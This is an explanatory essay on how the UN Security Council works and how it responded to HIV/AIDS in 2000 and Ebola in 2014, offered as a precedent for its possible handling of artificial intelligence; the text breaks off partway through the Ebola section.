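# The UN Security Council's handling of pandemics as a precedent for artificial intelligence

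## What can the Security Council do about a danger that is not an armed attack?

The member states of the United Nations have given its fifteen-member Security Council the main responsibility for international peace and security. The Council sends peacekeepers, imposes sanctions and can authorize the use of force. It has also adopted six resolutions on epidemics: two on HIV/AIDS (2000 and 2011), two on Ebola (2014 and 2018) and two on COVID-19 (2020 and 2021). It has held meetings on artificial intelligence since July 2023.

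The Council's responses to epidemics are among the few examples of how it handles a danger that spreads fast, crosses borders and begins without an attack, so they are an obvious place to look for what it might do about AI. How well they predict that depends partly on who votes, what a vote can produce and what the UN Charter allows, none of which has much to do with disease.

### Who votes, and who can block

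The Security Council has five permanent members, known as the P5: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly, in which all 193 UN members have a seat, elects the other ten for two-year terms. Each of the fifteen has one vote. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, and any P5 member can veto it by voting against it.

An abstention by a permanent member does not count as a veto. The United Nations Charter, the founding treaty of 1945, requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members, but in practice the Council treats a permanent member that abstains or stays away as concurring. A permanent member that dislikes a text can therefore let it through without endorsing it. *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019), published by Security Council Report, a New York non-profit that follows the Council, sets out the practice in detail.

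Two draft resolutions on Western Sahara failed in the Council on 30 October 2026, one because of a veto and the other for lack of votes. Lederer (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, that Russia vetoed an American draft that would have backed Morocco's claim to the territory and closed the UN mission there. The Council then voted on a Russian draft to extend the mission for a year. It got three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions, so the United States did not need its veto. The mission lost its mandate the next day, although neither draft would have closed it that soon.

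The United Nations would not have been founded without the veto. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) recounts how, at the San Francisco conference of 1945, the American senator Tom Connally told doubters that defeating the veto meant tearing up the Charter, and then tore up his copy of the draft. By 7 April 2026 the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes, according to the *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), which leaves out two cast in private. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 156, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 22 and France 18. France and the United Kingdom have cast none since 1989. China vetoed fifteen times between 2007 and the end of 2025, every time alongside Russia.

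These totals understate the veto's effect. Often a permanent member only has to hint at a veto, and the sponsors never put their draft to a vote. Diplomats call this a "pocket veto", and it usually leaves no public record. The way resolutions are drafted also adds to the P5's influence. France, the United Kingdom and the United States lead the drafting on most of the conflicts before the Council. According to the *Handbook*, they tend to agree on a text among themselves, then negotiate with China and Russia, and only then show it to the elected members, often close to the vote. Any member may start its own draft, but this is harder.

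There are two checks on the veto, both weak. Since April 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of a veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) records one such meeting on 1 October 2026, after China and Russia blocked a panel of experts on Iran sanctions. These meetings cannot undo a veto. The UN Charter also requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful ways of settling it, but no member has abstained on that ground since 1960, so permanent members still vote on their own disputes.

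### Getting a meeting is easier than getting a decision

The veto applies only to substantive decisions. Decisions on "procedural matters" require the votes of any nine members, so a no from the United States or China counts the same as a no from an elected member. The Charter does not list which matters are procedural, and in the early years members sometimes had to vote first on whether a matter was procedural. Practice has since settled the main cases, and holding a meeting, putting an item on the agenda and inviting someone to speak are all procedural.

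No permanent member can alone stop the Council from discussing a subject, but supporters of a meeting still need nine votes and may not get them. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024) counts twelve procedural votes from 2014 to February 2020, of which six failed and four passed with exactly nine votes, the minimum. Sponsors learned to prepare, and on some occasions nine or more members signed a letter requesting the meeting, which settled the result in advance.

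Most meetings need no vote, because the members agree on a programme each month. The president has much influence over that programme. The presidency passes to a new member every month, in English alphabetical order, and the president usually adds events on a theme it chooses. A small elected state can therefore put a new subject before the Council, provided the other members do not resist too strongly. Much of this is custom. The Council's rules of procedure have been "provisional" since 1946, and its members collect their working practices in a separate note, last updated in 2024, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

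### From a conversation to an order

What the Council can do about a subject runs from an informal talk to a binding order backed by force.

| Step | What it takes | What comes of it |
|---|---|---|
| Arria-formula meeting | One member willing to host | Informal discussion, no Council decision |
| Briefing | Agreement on the programme, or nine votes | An official or expert reports; members respond on the record |
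| Open debate | The same | States outside the Council speak too |
| Press statement | Consent of all fifteen | A text for the media |
| Presidential statement | Consent of all fifteen | A formal text, adopted in a public meeting |
| Resolution | Nine votes and no veto | Recommendations, binding decisions, or a mixture |
| Chapter VII measures | A resolution, plus a finding that peace is under threat or broken | Sanctions or military action |

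The Arria-formula meeting is named after Diego Arria, the Venezuelan ambassador who hosted the first one in 1992. A Bosnian Croat priest wanted to tell Council members about the war in Bosnia, and no existing meeting format suited him (Security Council Report, 2025). Members have since used the format for subjects that the full Council is not ready to take up, but a single member's objection has been enough to stop the UN from webcasting a meeting.

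The weaker of these steps are sometimes harder to take. A press statement has no legal force, but any one of the fifteen members can block it. A resolution can pass with six abstentions, or with several elected members voting against it. A permanent member with doubts can abstain on a resolution, but it has no comparable way to stand aside from a statement made in the name of all members. A long run of meetings without an agreed text is therefore poor evidence that the members do not care about a subject, since a single member's objection may be the reason.

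The procedure is also quick when the members want it to be. The Council customarily waits at least 24 hours to vote after a draft's sponsors submit it in final form ("in blue", after the ink once used), but it has moved faster. On 10 April 2018 it voted on a Russian draft about chemical weapons in Syria that members had received that morning. When a resolution takes months, it is because members are negotiating or waiting for a permanent member to give way.

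### What the Charter allows

Under Article 24 of the Charter, the member states give the Council "primary responsibility" for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. Under Article 25, they agree to accept and carry out its decisions. Together, these articles allow the Council's fifteen members to bind the other 178 states.

Under Chapter VI of the Charter, which is about settling disputes peacefully, the Council mostly makes recommendations. If a dispute is likely to endanger peace, Article 33 requires the parties to try negotiation, mediation, arbitration or some other peaceful means first, and the Council may call on them to do so. Article 34 lets the Council investigate any dispute, or any situation that might lead to international friction, to find out whether it is likely to endanger peace.

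To use its enforcement powers under Chapter VII, the Council must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then make recommendations or order measures. Article 41 covers measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport and communications or breaking off diplomatic relations. Economic sanctions are the most common. If measures short of force would not be enough, Article 42 allows action by air, sea or land forces.

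The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council's members make a political judgement, by vote, about whether one exists. They have extended the term from wars between states to civil wars, grave abuses of human rights, terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. A resolution's wording also affects its force. Generally, what the Council "decides" is binding, while what it "calls upon" states to do is a recommendation. In 1971 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, advised interpreting each resolution case by case, considering its wording, the discussions behind it and the Charter articles it invokes. The Council need not name the article it is using, and being vague about this can help members who disagree to vote for the same text.

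Almost every tool in Chapter VII puts pressure on somebody. Sanctions and blockades work, when they work, because a government or an armed group would rather change course than endure them. Pressure has no effect on a virus, so in an epidemic the Council can only direct people and institutions, such as armies that could stop fighting, governments that close borders or withhold information, and peacekeepers who could guard a clinic. That is a narrower job than stopping the epidemic, but it may still be worth doing.

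The UN's founders gave the Council one task that concerned technology more than any particular dispute. Article 26 of the Charter makes it responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments. The Council set up a commission on conventional arms in 1947, but the Soviet Union and the United States disagreed over whether disarmament or collective security should come first. The Council dissolved the commission in 1952 and has done little under the article since.

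### The summit of January 1992

During the Cold War the Council dealt mainly with armed conflict and its aftermath. Its members announced a wider view on 31 January 1992, at a meeting of heads of state and government proposed by the British prime minister, John Major. At a press conference that day, Major said the meeting was being held then because a new Secretary-General had taken office and Russia was taking its seat on the Council (John Major Archive, *Mr Major's Joint Press Conference with UN Secretary General*, 1992).

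The leaders' statement, published as the *Note by the President of the Security Council* (1992), said that an absence of war between states did not by itself ensure peace. It described "non-military sources of instability in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields" as threats to peace and security. Advocates of a broader Council agenda can cite that sentence, but its value as a mandate is limited. The statement was not a resolution and ordered nothing, and its list of fields did not mention health. In the next sentence, the Council looked to the UN membership as a whole, working through the appropriate bodies, to address these threats, rather than claiming that work for itself.

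Scholars now call such dangers non-traditional threats. In *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council's Mandate*, Pobjie (2021) applies the term to pandemics and the climate crisis, which fall outside the military model of security. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) adds threats arising from computer code. Council members have never agreed on how far the category extends. In December 2021, Russia vetoed a draft resolution on climate change and security, and China abstained.

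### Health already had an agency

The appropriate body for disease was the World Health Organization (WHO), founded in 1948. The UN Charter treats health as a matter of economic and social cooperation, which it assigns to the General Assembly and, under the Assembly's authority, to the Economic and Social Council. Specialized agencies such as the WHO handle individual fields. The Security Council has no role in this arrangement, except that Article 65 lets it ask the Economic and Social Council for help.

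In an outbreak, the WHO collects and checks reports, advises governments on testing and treatment, sends specialists and helps to organize supplies. It works under the International Health Regulations (IHR), binding rules that states adopted in their current form in 2005. A government that detects an unusual health event must assess whether its impact on public health is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade. If at least two of these criteria are met, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. The WHO may also ask a government to verify unofficial reports, such as those in the press.

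The Director-General, who heads the WHO, can then declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). The event has to be extraordinary, pose a risk to other states through the spread of disease, and potentially need a coordinated international response. The Director-General makes the decision after hearing advice from a committee of outside experts. The Director-General also issues temporary recommendations with the declaration, on matters such as screening and travel, which lapse after three months unless renewed. Amendments that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency".

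Governments can ignore the WHO's recommendations. The WHO cannot impose sanctions on a state that hides an outbreak, and it has no troops to protect its staff in a war zone. It also depends on the goodwill of governments it may have to embarrass. According to *The Security Council and COVID-19* (Villarreal, 2021), the agency's early statements on the West African Ebola epidemic deferred to the governments of Guinea and Sierra Leone, which were reluctant to raise a global alarm. The Security Council can impose sanctions and authorize troop deployments, but it has no medical expertise of its own.

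### Turning a disease into a security matter

Securitization means presenting an issue as a security threat to justify exceptional attention or measures. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and other international relations scholars developed the idea in the 1990s. They studied what happens when leaders describe something as a threat and an audience accepts the description, whatever the size of the danger. On this view, the Council is an unusually powerful place to make such a claim because its members can follow it with binding orders.

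Villarreal distinguishes two ways the Council has handled disease. "Diseases within security" are outbreaks that occur amid a war or general instability that the Council is already dealing with, such as Ebola in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018. "Securitized diseases" are outbreaks that are themselves the threat because of the disorder they could cause, such as Ebola in West Africa in 2014. The distinction matters in practice because the Council had a peacekeeping mission and years of involvement to build on in the Congo, and would have had far less to work with if the outbreak had been in a country at peace.

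The argument for treating a disease as a security threat is that doing so brings in heads of government, money, and soldiers who can move supplies when a health system has collapsed. But the Council's mandate requires it to put peace and security first, and medical work can suffer as a result. The International Health Regulations also exclude security measures from their definition of a "health measure", so it is unclear whether a cordon that soldiers help to run counts as one. The Council does not choose outbreaks by medical need alone, and it left some later Ebola outbreaks to the health authorities. Villarreal attributes its uneven record partly to how severe a disease is and whether there is a war nearby, and partly to the shifting political aims of its members, especially the five permanent ones.

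## How did HIV/AIDS reach the Security Council, and was the security argument sound?

HIV/AIDS was the first disease that the Security Council discussed as a threat to security. The Council took it up on 10 January 2000, when the epidemic was nearly twenty years old. It did so because the United States held the presidency that month, and the US ambassador, Richard Holbrooke, wanted to devote the month to Africa and begin with AIDS. No particular outbreak or war prompted the meeting. Time's *Addressing Africa's Agony*, a news report from the same month, put the number of people living with HIV at 33.6 million, 23.3 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa.

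Holbrooke had recently visited Africa. In Namibia, six women with HIV came to a meeting in a covered van and talked in a curtained room because they would have lost their jobs if they had been seen, according to The Village Voice's *A New Kind of Crisis*. In a 2006 interview quoted by The Wire Science, Holbrooke recalled that everyone in New York, including his own staff, had objected to the idea of a Council meeting because "it's not in the UN charter".

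### The meeting of 10 January 2000

Al Gore, the American vice-president, chaired the morning session and Holbrooke the afternoon. More than 40 people spoke over more than seven hours, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Debate on Impact of AIDS on Peace and Security* (2000).

Gore based the case for calling AIDS a security threat partly on the number of deaths. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *4087th Meeting* (2000), he said that protecting lives is at the heart of security and predicted that AIDS would kill about as many people in the coming decade as all the wars of the twentieth century. His prediction was far too high, as AIDS killed roughly 20 million people in those ten years, fewer than the Second World War alone. Gore also argued that the disease weakened the institutions that hold a society together by killing teachers, workers, soldiers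 and peacekeepers.

Secretary-General Kofi Annan described how AIDS might lead to war. It had killed about ten times as many Africans as armed conflict in the previous year. It overwhelmed health services, orphaned millions of children and killed health workers and teachers, which caused social and economic crises. Those crises threatened political stability and made conflict more likely in countries that were already unstable. Conflict then spread the virus further by displacing people and wrecking clinics and schools. Annan nevertheless proposed only that the Council keep wars from spreading AIDS and from hindering the agencies fighting it.

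Gore told the members that the meeting set a precedent for a wider security agenda, which would include the environment, drugs, corruption, terrorism and new pandemics. He announced that the administration would ask Congress for another $100 million, bringing American spending on AIDS abroad to $325 million. Peter Piot, head of the Joint United Nations Programme on HIV/AIDS (UNAIDS), estimated the need at between $1 billion and $3 billion a year.

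Gore was running for president, and activists had attacked him the previous summer for allegedly supporting American drug companies that wanted to block generic AIDS medicines in South Africa. Time reported that the announcement appealed to those voters, and that the meeting strengthened Holbrooke's chances of becoming secretary of state under a President Gore. This political context helps to explain why the United States made the security argument in January 2000, but it has no bearing on whether the argument was right.

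### Who doubted that AIDS belonged there

China and Russia did not speak at either session, which the political scientist Simon Rushton confirmed from the transcripts. Holbrooke told The Village Voice that he had worried about Russia, China and France, but that the French and Chinese had come round and the Russians had accepted the meeting while refusing to speak at it. According to Time, both China and Russia stayed out of the discussion because they considered the Council the wrong forum. Rushton (2009) also points out in *HIV/AIDS and Security in the UN System* that many countries that supplied peacekeepers seem to have opposed the resolution that followed.

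Some of the doubts came from Africa. Namibia, an elected member with a severe epidemic, sent its health minister, Libertine Amathila, who said AIDS was outside the Council's purview. She thought the Council could help by doing its ordinary job of ending wars, which would let African governments spend more on health, and she urged arms producers to stop supplying rebels. Brazil, which was not then a member, welcomed the debate on the understanding that the Council would not take over the work of other UN bodies.

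The members who accepted AIDS as a subject for the Council were unsure what to do about it. In the afternoon session, the British ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, asked what role the Council would play and warned that rhetoric would not help (UN Security Council, *4087th Meeting (Resumption 1)*, 2000). The Dutch ambassador, Peter van Walsum, concluded that the Council could mainly raise awareness, and suggested that it focus on soldiers, since governments command them. The meeting ended with no specific action. Holbrooke's spokesperson said "We don't know yet" when POZ, an American magazine for people with HIV, asked about the follow-up (*Cheap Veep*).

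### Resolution 1308, paragraph by paragraph

Six months later, the Council followed up with a resolution close to what van Walsum had suggested. On 17 July 2000 all fifteen members voted for the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1308 (2000)* (2000), the Council's first on a health issue. It has fifteen introductory paragraphs and six numbered ones.

The resolution's introduction addresses the worldwide epidemic. The Council expresses deep concern about the extent of HIV/AIDS, especially in Africa, and recognizes that the disease can devastate every level of society. It notes that violence and instability make the epidemic worse, and adds that AIDS, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". This is much weaker than a finding of a threat to the peace, although *HIV and National Security* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2005) describes the resolution as stipulating that HIV is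 a security threat to the world's nations. Several other paragraphs in the introduction acknowledge the roles of the General Assembly, the Economic and Social Council and UNAIDS, to reassure states that feared the Security Council would take over.

The numbered paragraphs, where the Council turns to action, are nearly all about peacekeepers.

| Paragraph | What the Council did | Whom it addressed |
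|---|---|---|
| 1 | Expressed concern about the possible damage to peacekeepers' health | Nobody in particular |
| 2 | Encouraged long-term strategies for education, prevention, voluntary and confidential testing, counselling and treatment of troops before they deploy | Interested states without such programmes |
| 3 | Requested more training on HIV prevention, before and during deployment | The Secretary-General |
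| 4 | Encouraged cooperation between national bodies on the same services | Interested states |
| 5 | Encouraged better country profiles, showing each country's policies and best practice | UNAIDS |
| 6 | Expressed "keen interest" in more discussion of prevention and access to treatment | UN bodies, states, industry and others |

Only the resolution's third paragraph contains a request, and it concerns the UN's own staff work. The fifth comes closest to a reporting system, but it does not require any government to report. *Holbrooke following UN Vote on AIDS Resolution* (Holbrooke, 2000) makes the text sound firmer than it is. In it, the ambassador said that the resolution urged states to introduce voluntary testing for all military personnel and asked the Secretary-General to find ways of tracking their policies. The Council had only encouraged "interested" states to "consider" testing programmes.

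British telegrams that Rushton obtained under freedom of information law show some of the bargaining. On 13 July the Foreign Office told its mission in New York that the draft did not obviously fall within the Council's competence, but that the mission should keep helping the Americans by shortening and amending it. Two days later the draft still ended with the Council deciding to "remain actively seized of the matter", the usual formula for keeping a subject on its agenda. By the time of the vote, the "keen interest" paragraph had replaced that ending. The resolution's broad claims about AIDS and stability are all in its introduction. Rushton quotes Michael Wood, a former British legal adviser, who warned that negotiators use the introductions of resolutions as "a dumping ground" for proposals that members will not accept in the numbered part.

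Peacekeeping was a sensible place to compromise because it was plainly the Council's business. Holbrooke's worry about HIV had also begun with peacekeepers. On a private visit to Cambodia in 1992, he concluded that UN forces were spreading the virus there, and he wrote to the mission's leaders about it. He now warned that it would be a "supreme irony" if troops sent to stop a war spread a disease that killed more people than the war.

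Testing was the hardest point. In January Holbrooke had wanted the UN to insist on it, but he met what he called enormous resistance from African governments, which cited stigma and privacy. Money was also at stake, since poor countries can earn hard currency by supplying peacekeepers. Holbrooke explained in *Security Council Discusses Connection Between Peacekeepers, HIV/AIDS* (Aita, 2001) that some governments did not test because of the cost, or because so many of their soldiers had HIV that testing would reveal they could not field a force. By July he accepted that compulsory testing would violate national sovereignty. In the record of the vote, the UN Security Council's *4172nd meeting* (2000), Piot also objects on medical grounds, saying that testing people without their consent often drives an epidemic underground.

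The resulting resolution described a danger to tens of millions of people but proposed measures mainly for UN peacekeepers, who then numbered fewer than 50,000 soldiers and police.

### What changed in peacekeeping

The resolution had some effect within that narrow field. On 19 January 2001 UNAIDS and the UN's peacekeeping department agreed to work together on codes of conduct, voluntary testing and counselling, care for infected peacekeepers, condom supplies and education. The Council discussed the subject the same day, at Holbrooke's last Council meeting as ambassador, and he complained about the progress so far. According to Aita, he criticised the booklets that the UN gave to peacekeepers, which were five years old, did not mention resolution 1308, and first stated that AIDS kills on page 10, in very small print. The peacekeeping department's medical office had three vacancies. Holbrooke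 doubted that the UN was spending even $500,000 to protect its peacekeepers from HIV.

Much of this later improved. HIV received little attention as a peacekeeping issue before 2000, but by the end of the decade most major missions had full-time AIDS advisers, according to Rushton. Troops received awareness cards and training before and during their missions. The UN had to offer all mission personnel free, voluntary testing, and it took steps to supply condoms and kits for preventing infection after exposure to the virus. In some places peacekeepers also taught local people about prevention. Piot complained in 2003 that the Council had left AIDS out of several resolutions creating or extending missions, even in regions with major epidemics. A paragraph on HIV later became common in mission mandates.

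It is much harder to tell whether any of this prevented infections. Jean-Marie Guéhenno, who headed the peacekeeping department, told the Council in 2001 that peacekeepers could undeniably catch or transmit HIV on a mission, and that this must already have happened. But the UN had no figures, and many of the countries that sent or received troops lacked the means to collect them, so there was no baseline for measuring a mission's effect. The visible achievements are therefore the things the UN provided, such as advisers, cards and test kits, rather than infections prevented.

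The Council returned to the subject in June 2001, November 2003 and July 2005, but then its interest faded. It held no meeting on HIV in 2007, and nobody mentioned AIDS when heads of state and government spoke at a Council meeting on peace and security in Africa that September. The Council did not adopt its second resolution on HIV, resolution 1983, until 2011. *Dimensions of Health Security* counts it, along with resolution 1308 and the 2014 resolution on Ebola, as recognition that health problems can threaten international peace. The Council was still acting through peacekeeping, but it went somewhat further than before by encouraging missions to include HIV prevention, treatment and care in their work with local institutions, and by connecting the epidemic to sexual violence in war.

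### Were African armies and states about to collapse?

Canada's representative told the Council in January 2000 that defence ministries in sub-Saharan Africa reported HIV infection rates averaging 20 to 40 per cent in their forces. Van Walsum cited a UNAIDS report that military rates might be two to five times those of civilians. If these figures were right, armies would lose commanders and trained soldiers faster than they could replace them, and Africa would have fewer peacekeepers to offer.

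UNAIDS later commissioned Tony Barnett and Gwyn Prins of the London School of Economics to review the evidence, partly to give the Council firmer evidence to work from. Their 2005 report, which Rushton quotes at length, was scathing. They found that writers had copied high infection figures from one secondary source to another, and called the results "factoids", or "soft opinions that have hardened into facts". They objected to confident extrapolation from very poor data, but did not deny that HIV could harm peacekeepers and other uniformed services. Rushton believes that the report helped push AIDS off the Council's agenda.

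In 2006, Alan Whiteside, Alex de Waal and Tsadkan Gebre-Tensae, a former chief of staff of the Ethiopian armed forces, published what they called a "sober appraisal" of AIDS and African militaries. Rushton places it among the studies that re-examined the security claims, many of which did not hold up. There is also reason to doubt that armies must always have much higher HIV rates than the population around them. They recruit mostly young men, among whom HIV is less common than among older adults, and some armies reject recruits who test positive. Soldiers may well face greater risks after joining, but how much greater depends on the army and where it serves.

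The prediction of state collapse was even less well supported. Canada's representative said that between a third and a half of Africans working in health, education, security and the civil service would probably die of AIDS within five to ten years. Writers on security went on to suggest that armies would crumble and states would fall. They drew partly on research on the Soviet Union, where infant mortality had risen before the collapse. The Cairo Review's *Governing a World with HIV and Aids* describes how the Soviet case, and an American government task force's work on predicting state failure, encouraged interest in health as a warning sign. The task force's best model used infant mortality as one of three variables. But infant mortality can help predict state failure without causing it, because many infants die where governments are already failing. AIDS also mostly kills adults.

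Botswana remained a stable democracy even though about a quarter of its adults had HIV in the early 2000s. Supporters of the security argument can reply that the Council spoke of an epidemic left "unchecked", and that antiretroviral drugs spread from about 2003, so nobody saw one run its full course. That is a fair point about the long run, but it does not apply to the forecasts made in 2000, which covered the next five to ten years, when few Africans with HIV were getting treatment. The epidemic did enormous damage to families, schools and hospitals, but the argument was wrong to infer that political collapse would follow.

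In July 2005, the Council on Foreign Relations announced in *Council Report Finds Direct Link Between HIV/AIDS Pandemic and National Security* that the pandemic was weakening economies, governments, armies and police forces throughout the world. It also acknowledged a wide reluctance to see AIDS as a security priority for less affected places such as Europe, Japan and the United States. In *HIV/AIDS and security* (2010), McInnes and Rushton concluded that advocates of the security argument had overestimated both the strength of the evidence and the political consensus.

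### Was it wise to call AIDS a security threat?

In 2006, the political scientist Stefan Elbe considered whether treating HIV/AIDS as a security issue could do good even if the evidence for the argument was weak. Security language could make leaders pay attention to a disease they had ignored and release money for people who urgently needed it. But Elbe worried that it would put armies and intelligence services in charge, and they can override the rights of people with HIV. Security policy also tends to follow national self-interest, so governments might treat soldiers and officials first because the state depends on them. Portraying the illness as an overwhelming threat could also deepen the stigma that health workers were trying to remove.

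Resolution 1308 bears out part of this worry. It protected individual rights by making testing voluntary and confidential, but it was specific about treatment only for troops preparing to deploy, and offered everyone else "additional discussion". Holbrooke also saw a danger that soldiers with HIV would be dismissed, and strongly opposed this. The Village Voice pointed out that an African breadwinner often supported fifteen or more people. Elbe did not think theory could settle whether to use security language, but hoped that people who knew its dangers could reduce them.

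Scholars also disagree about whether the Council securitized AIDS. *Securitizing HIV/AIDS*, a study focused on China, reports that a number of them think it did, because leaders declared a threat, their audience accepted it, and new policies and money followed. Rushton is more sceptical that the audience accepted it. A permanent member could hardly have vetoed a resolution about such a human tragedy without great damage to its reputation, so the unanimous vote is weak evidence that members believed the argument. Rushton also doubts that condoms and awareness cards, however useful, count as emergency measures. Rushton's view seems the better one, given the British telegrams and the silence of two permanent members, which suggest that members agreed to the text without agreeing on the reason for it.

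### The special session and the Global Fund

The UN's larger response came in June 2001, when the General Assembly held a three-day special session on AIDS. The Council arguably helped bring it about. At the January 2000 meeting, Ukraine's ambassador, Volodymyr Yel'chenko, proposed that the Council recommend such a session, and Holbrooke drew the members' attention to the idea. The Assembly later agreed to hold one. Ukraine's representative told the Council in January 2001 that his delegation had made every effort to advance the proposal (UN Security Council, *4259th meeting (Resumption 1)*, 2001). However, Ukraine might have made the same proposal elsewhere.

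The security argument had not spread far by the time of the session. Of the 182 states that spoke, Rushton counted 32 that referred to AIDS as a matter of national or international security, and most did so briefly. No developing country said that the epidemic threatened its own stability, perhaps because few governments want to admit that they are losing control. Almost every speaker called AIDS a problem of economic development. Germany's health minister, however, said that viewing AIDS more broadly, as a matter of development, economics and "even security policy", had made a new international partnership possible.

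The case for linking the Council to the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria is weaker. States committed themselves to the fund at the special session, and it began work in 2002. France had proposed an international fund for AIDS treatment at the Council's January 2000 meeting, but it had been promoting the idea since 1997. Annan had brought African governments, donors and companies together to plan a larger response in December 1999, a month before the Council met. Aid was also growing generally. *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* puts total development assistance at $53.6 billion in 2000 and $61.1 billion in 2003, and credits the language of security and globalization with helping AIDS stand out among the causes competing for aid. Rushton accepts that the Council may have contributed by raising the profile of AIDS, but finds that the fund did not result directly from the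 Council's action and did not begin mainly as a response to a security threat.

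## Why did the Council act on Ebola in 2014 and 2018, and did it help?

The Council's AIDS resolution of 2000 described a danger to whole societies but dealt mainly with peacekeepers. The Council went further in September 2014, when it found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was itself a threat to international peace and security. It asked governments everywhere to provide medical teams and aircraft and to keep borders open.

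Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are ill or have died of it. In 2014 there was no licensed vaccine or treatment, and the disease killed more than half of the people known to have it. Health workers can still stop an outbreak by finding the sick early, isolating them, monitoring their contacts and burying the dead safely. This requires trained staff, vehicles and laboratories, as well as families willing to hand over a sick child or give up washing a body before burial.

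### Six months from the first reports to the vote

The outbreak began in December 2013. Officials started reporting it in March 2014, according to Global Observatory, a website of the International Peace Institute, a think tank. In May it seemed to be under control in Guinea, but new cases appeared in June and the disease took hold across the region. *The Mission to Stop Ebola* (Lupel and Snyder, 2017) puts total cases at 528 on 18 June and 5,335 on 14 September.

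Margaret Chan, the head of the World Health Organization, declared a public health emergency of international concern on 8 August. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), outside experts Chan appointed to review the agency's work, found "significant and unjustifiable delays" in that decision. The panel thought such a declaration took independence and courage, and that both had been missing in the early months.

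The UN's political leaders then moved quite quickly, as the dates in the UN's review of its own response show (United Nations, 2016). On 12 August Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed David Nabarro, a British doctor, to coordinate the UN's work on Ebola. On 29 August the presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone sent a joint letter asking the UN to organize international help. Ban proposed an emergency mission on 17 September, and the Council adopted resolution 2177 the next day, 41 days after the WHO's alarm and 20 days after the presidents' letter.

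New Zealand's ambassador recalled that Said Djinnit, the head of the UN's West Africa office, had warned Council members about Ebola at a briefing in July 2014. The members issued a press statement on 9 July but did not adopt a resolution on the epidemic for another ten weeks, during which the number of cases grew several times over.

### Why agreement came easily

The governments of the affected countries wanted the Council involved. Their foreign ministers came to the meeting, described the damage to their economies and thanked the countries that were sending help. Nobody had to accuse a government of hiding an outbreak, or force aid on one that had refused it.

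The United States, which held the Council presidency in September, led the effort. Its ambassador, Samantha Power, proposed an emergency meeting and, according to Global Observatory, used the planned reduction of the UN peacekeeping mission in Liberia to open the discussion. The mission had been there for eleven years, and the Council had its own reason to care about the epidemic because it put that work at risk. On 15 September, three days before the Ebola vote, the Council extended the mission for three months and halted the withdrawal of its troops through resolution 2176, according to Security Council Report's *International Peace and Security, and Pandemics*. Liberia, Guinea and Sierra Leone were also all on the agenda of the Peacebuilding Commission, a UN body that supports states recovering from conflict, and a UN peacebuilding mission had left Sierra Leone only that March.

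None of the permanent members had anything to fear from the discussion, because the outbreak had not started in any of their countries and no one blamed them for it. China and Russia, which had not spoken in the AIDS debate of January 2000, spoke this time and listed the aid they were giving. Russia had sent a team of epidemic specialists to Guinea, and China was sending supplies and experts.

All fifteen members voted for the resolution, and 134 states co-sponsored it, more than had co-sponsored any earlier Council resolution. (Power said 130 at the meeting.) This is good evidence that governments approved of it, but co-sponsoring did not require them to do anything. Power herself warned at the meeting that the resolution would not change the course of the epidemic unless adequate action followed.

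A few states still doubted that the Council was the right body to act. The United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014) summarizes the speeches of some 45 delegations. Colombia, not a Council member, argued that the crisis was not strictly a security matter and that the General Assembly should decide which body had the authority to handle it. Argentina, a Council member, wanted the Assembly to take responsibility for the proposed mission. Neither objection delayed the vote, since Ban was going to the Assembly anyway.

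### Was Ebola a threat to peace?

The Council reasoned about Ebola much as it had about AIDS, but with fewer countries and a shorter period in mind. In the resolution, members warned that the outbreak was undermining the stability of the worst-hit countries and might lead to civil unrest and a worse security situation "unless contained". Chan told them that the growing number of patients threatened to push governments to the brink of state failure. Liberia's foreign minister, Augustine Ngafuan, said that his country was already struggling to find work for its young people, some of them former fighters, and that Ebola had drawn attention away from this and from controlling small arms.

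Some of the damage was visible within weeks. On 14 October, Hervé Ladsous, the head of UN peacekeeping, briefed the Council on Liberia (UN Security Council, *Peace and security in Africa*, 2014). The country had postponed elections due that day, and its president had asked parliament for emergency powers but had not received them. Distrust of the state was growing, and a fifteen-year-old had died after soldiers wounded him in West Point, a poor district of the capital, Monrovia. But Ladsous reported no tangible deterioration in security so far.

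By November the economic forecasts were much worse. Liberia had expected growth of 5.9 per cent, but its finance minister now predicted a slight contraction. The World Bank estimated that 46 per cent of those working when the crisis began had lost their jobs. In Guinea, frightened communities attacked health teams. But no government fell and no war restarted. The forecast of unrest remains untested, because it is hard to know what would have happened if the epidemic had kept growing. It had a stronger basis than the claims about AIDS and African armies, because it concerned three named countries, two of them recently at war, where schools, clinics and markets were already closing.

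### What the Council asked for

In Resolution 2177, the Council encouraged the three governments to speed up diagnosis, isolation, treatment and public education. It called on other states to provide field hospitals with staff and supplies, laboratories, transport, airlift and medical evacuation. Evacuation mattered because foreign doctors and nurses were reluctant to volunteer without a guarantee that they would be flown out if they fell ill.

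The Council also called on states to lift general travel and border restrictions that isolated the three countries, and on airlines and shipping companies to keep their routes open. It urged states to follow the WHO's temporary recommendations and encouraged the WHO to strengthen its technical leadership. It asked Ban to speed up UN agencies' work and organize better public information.

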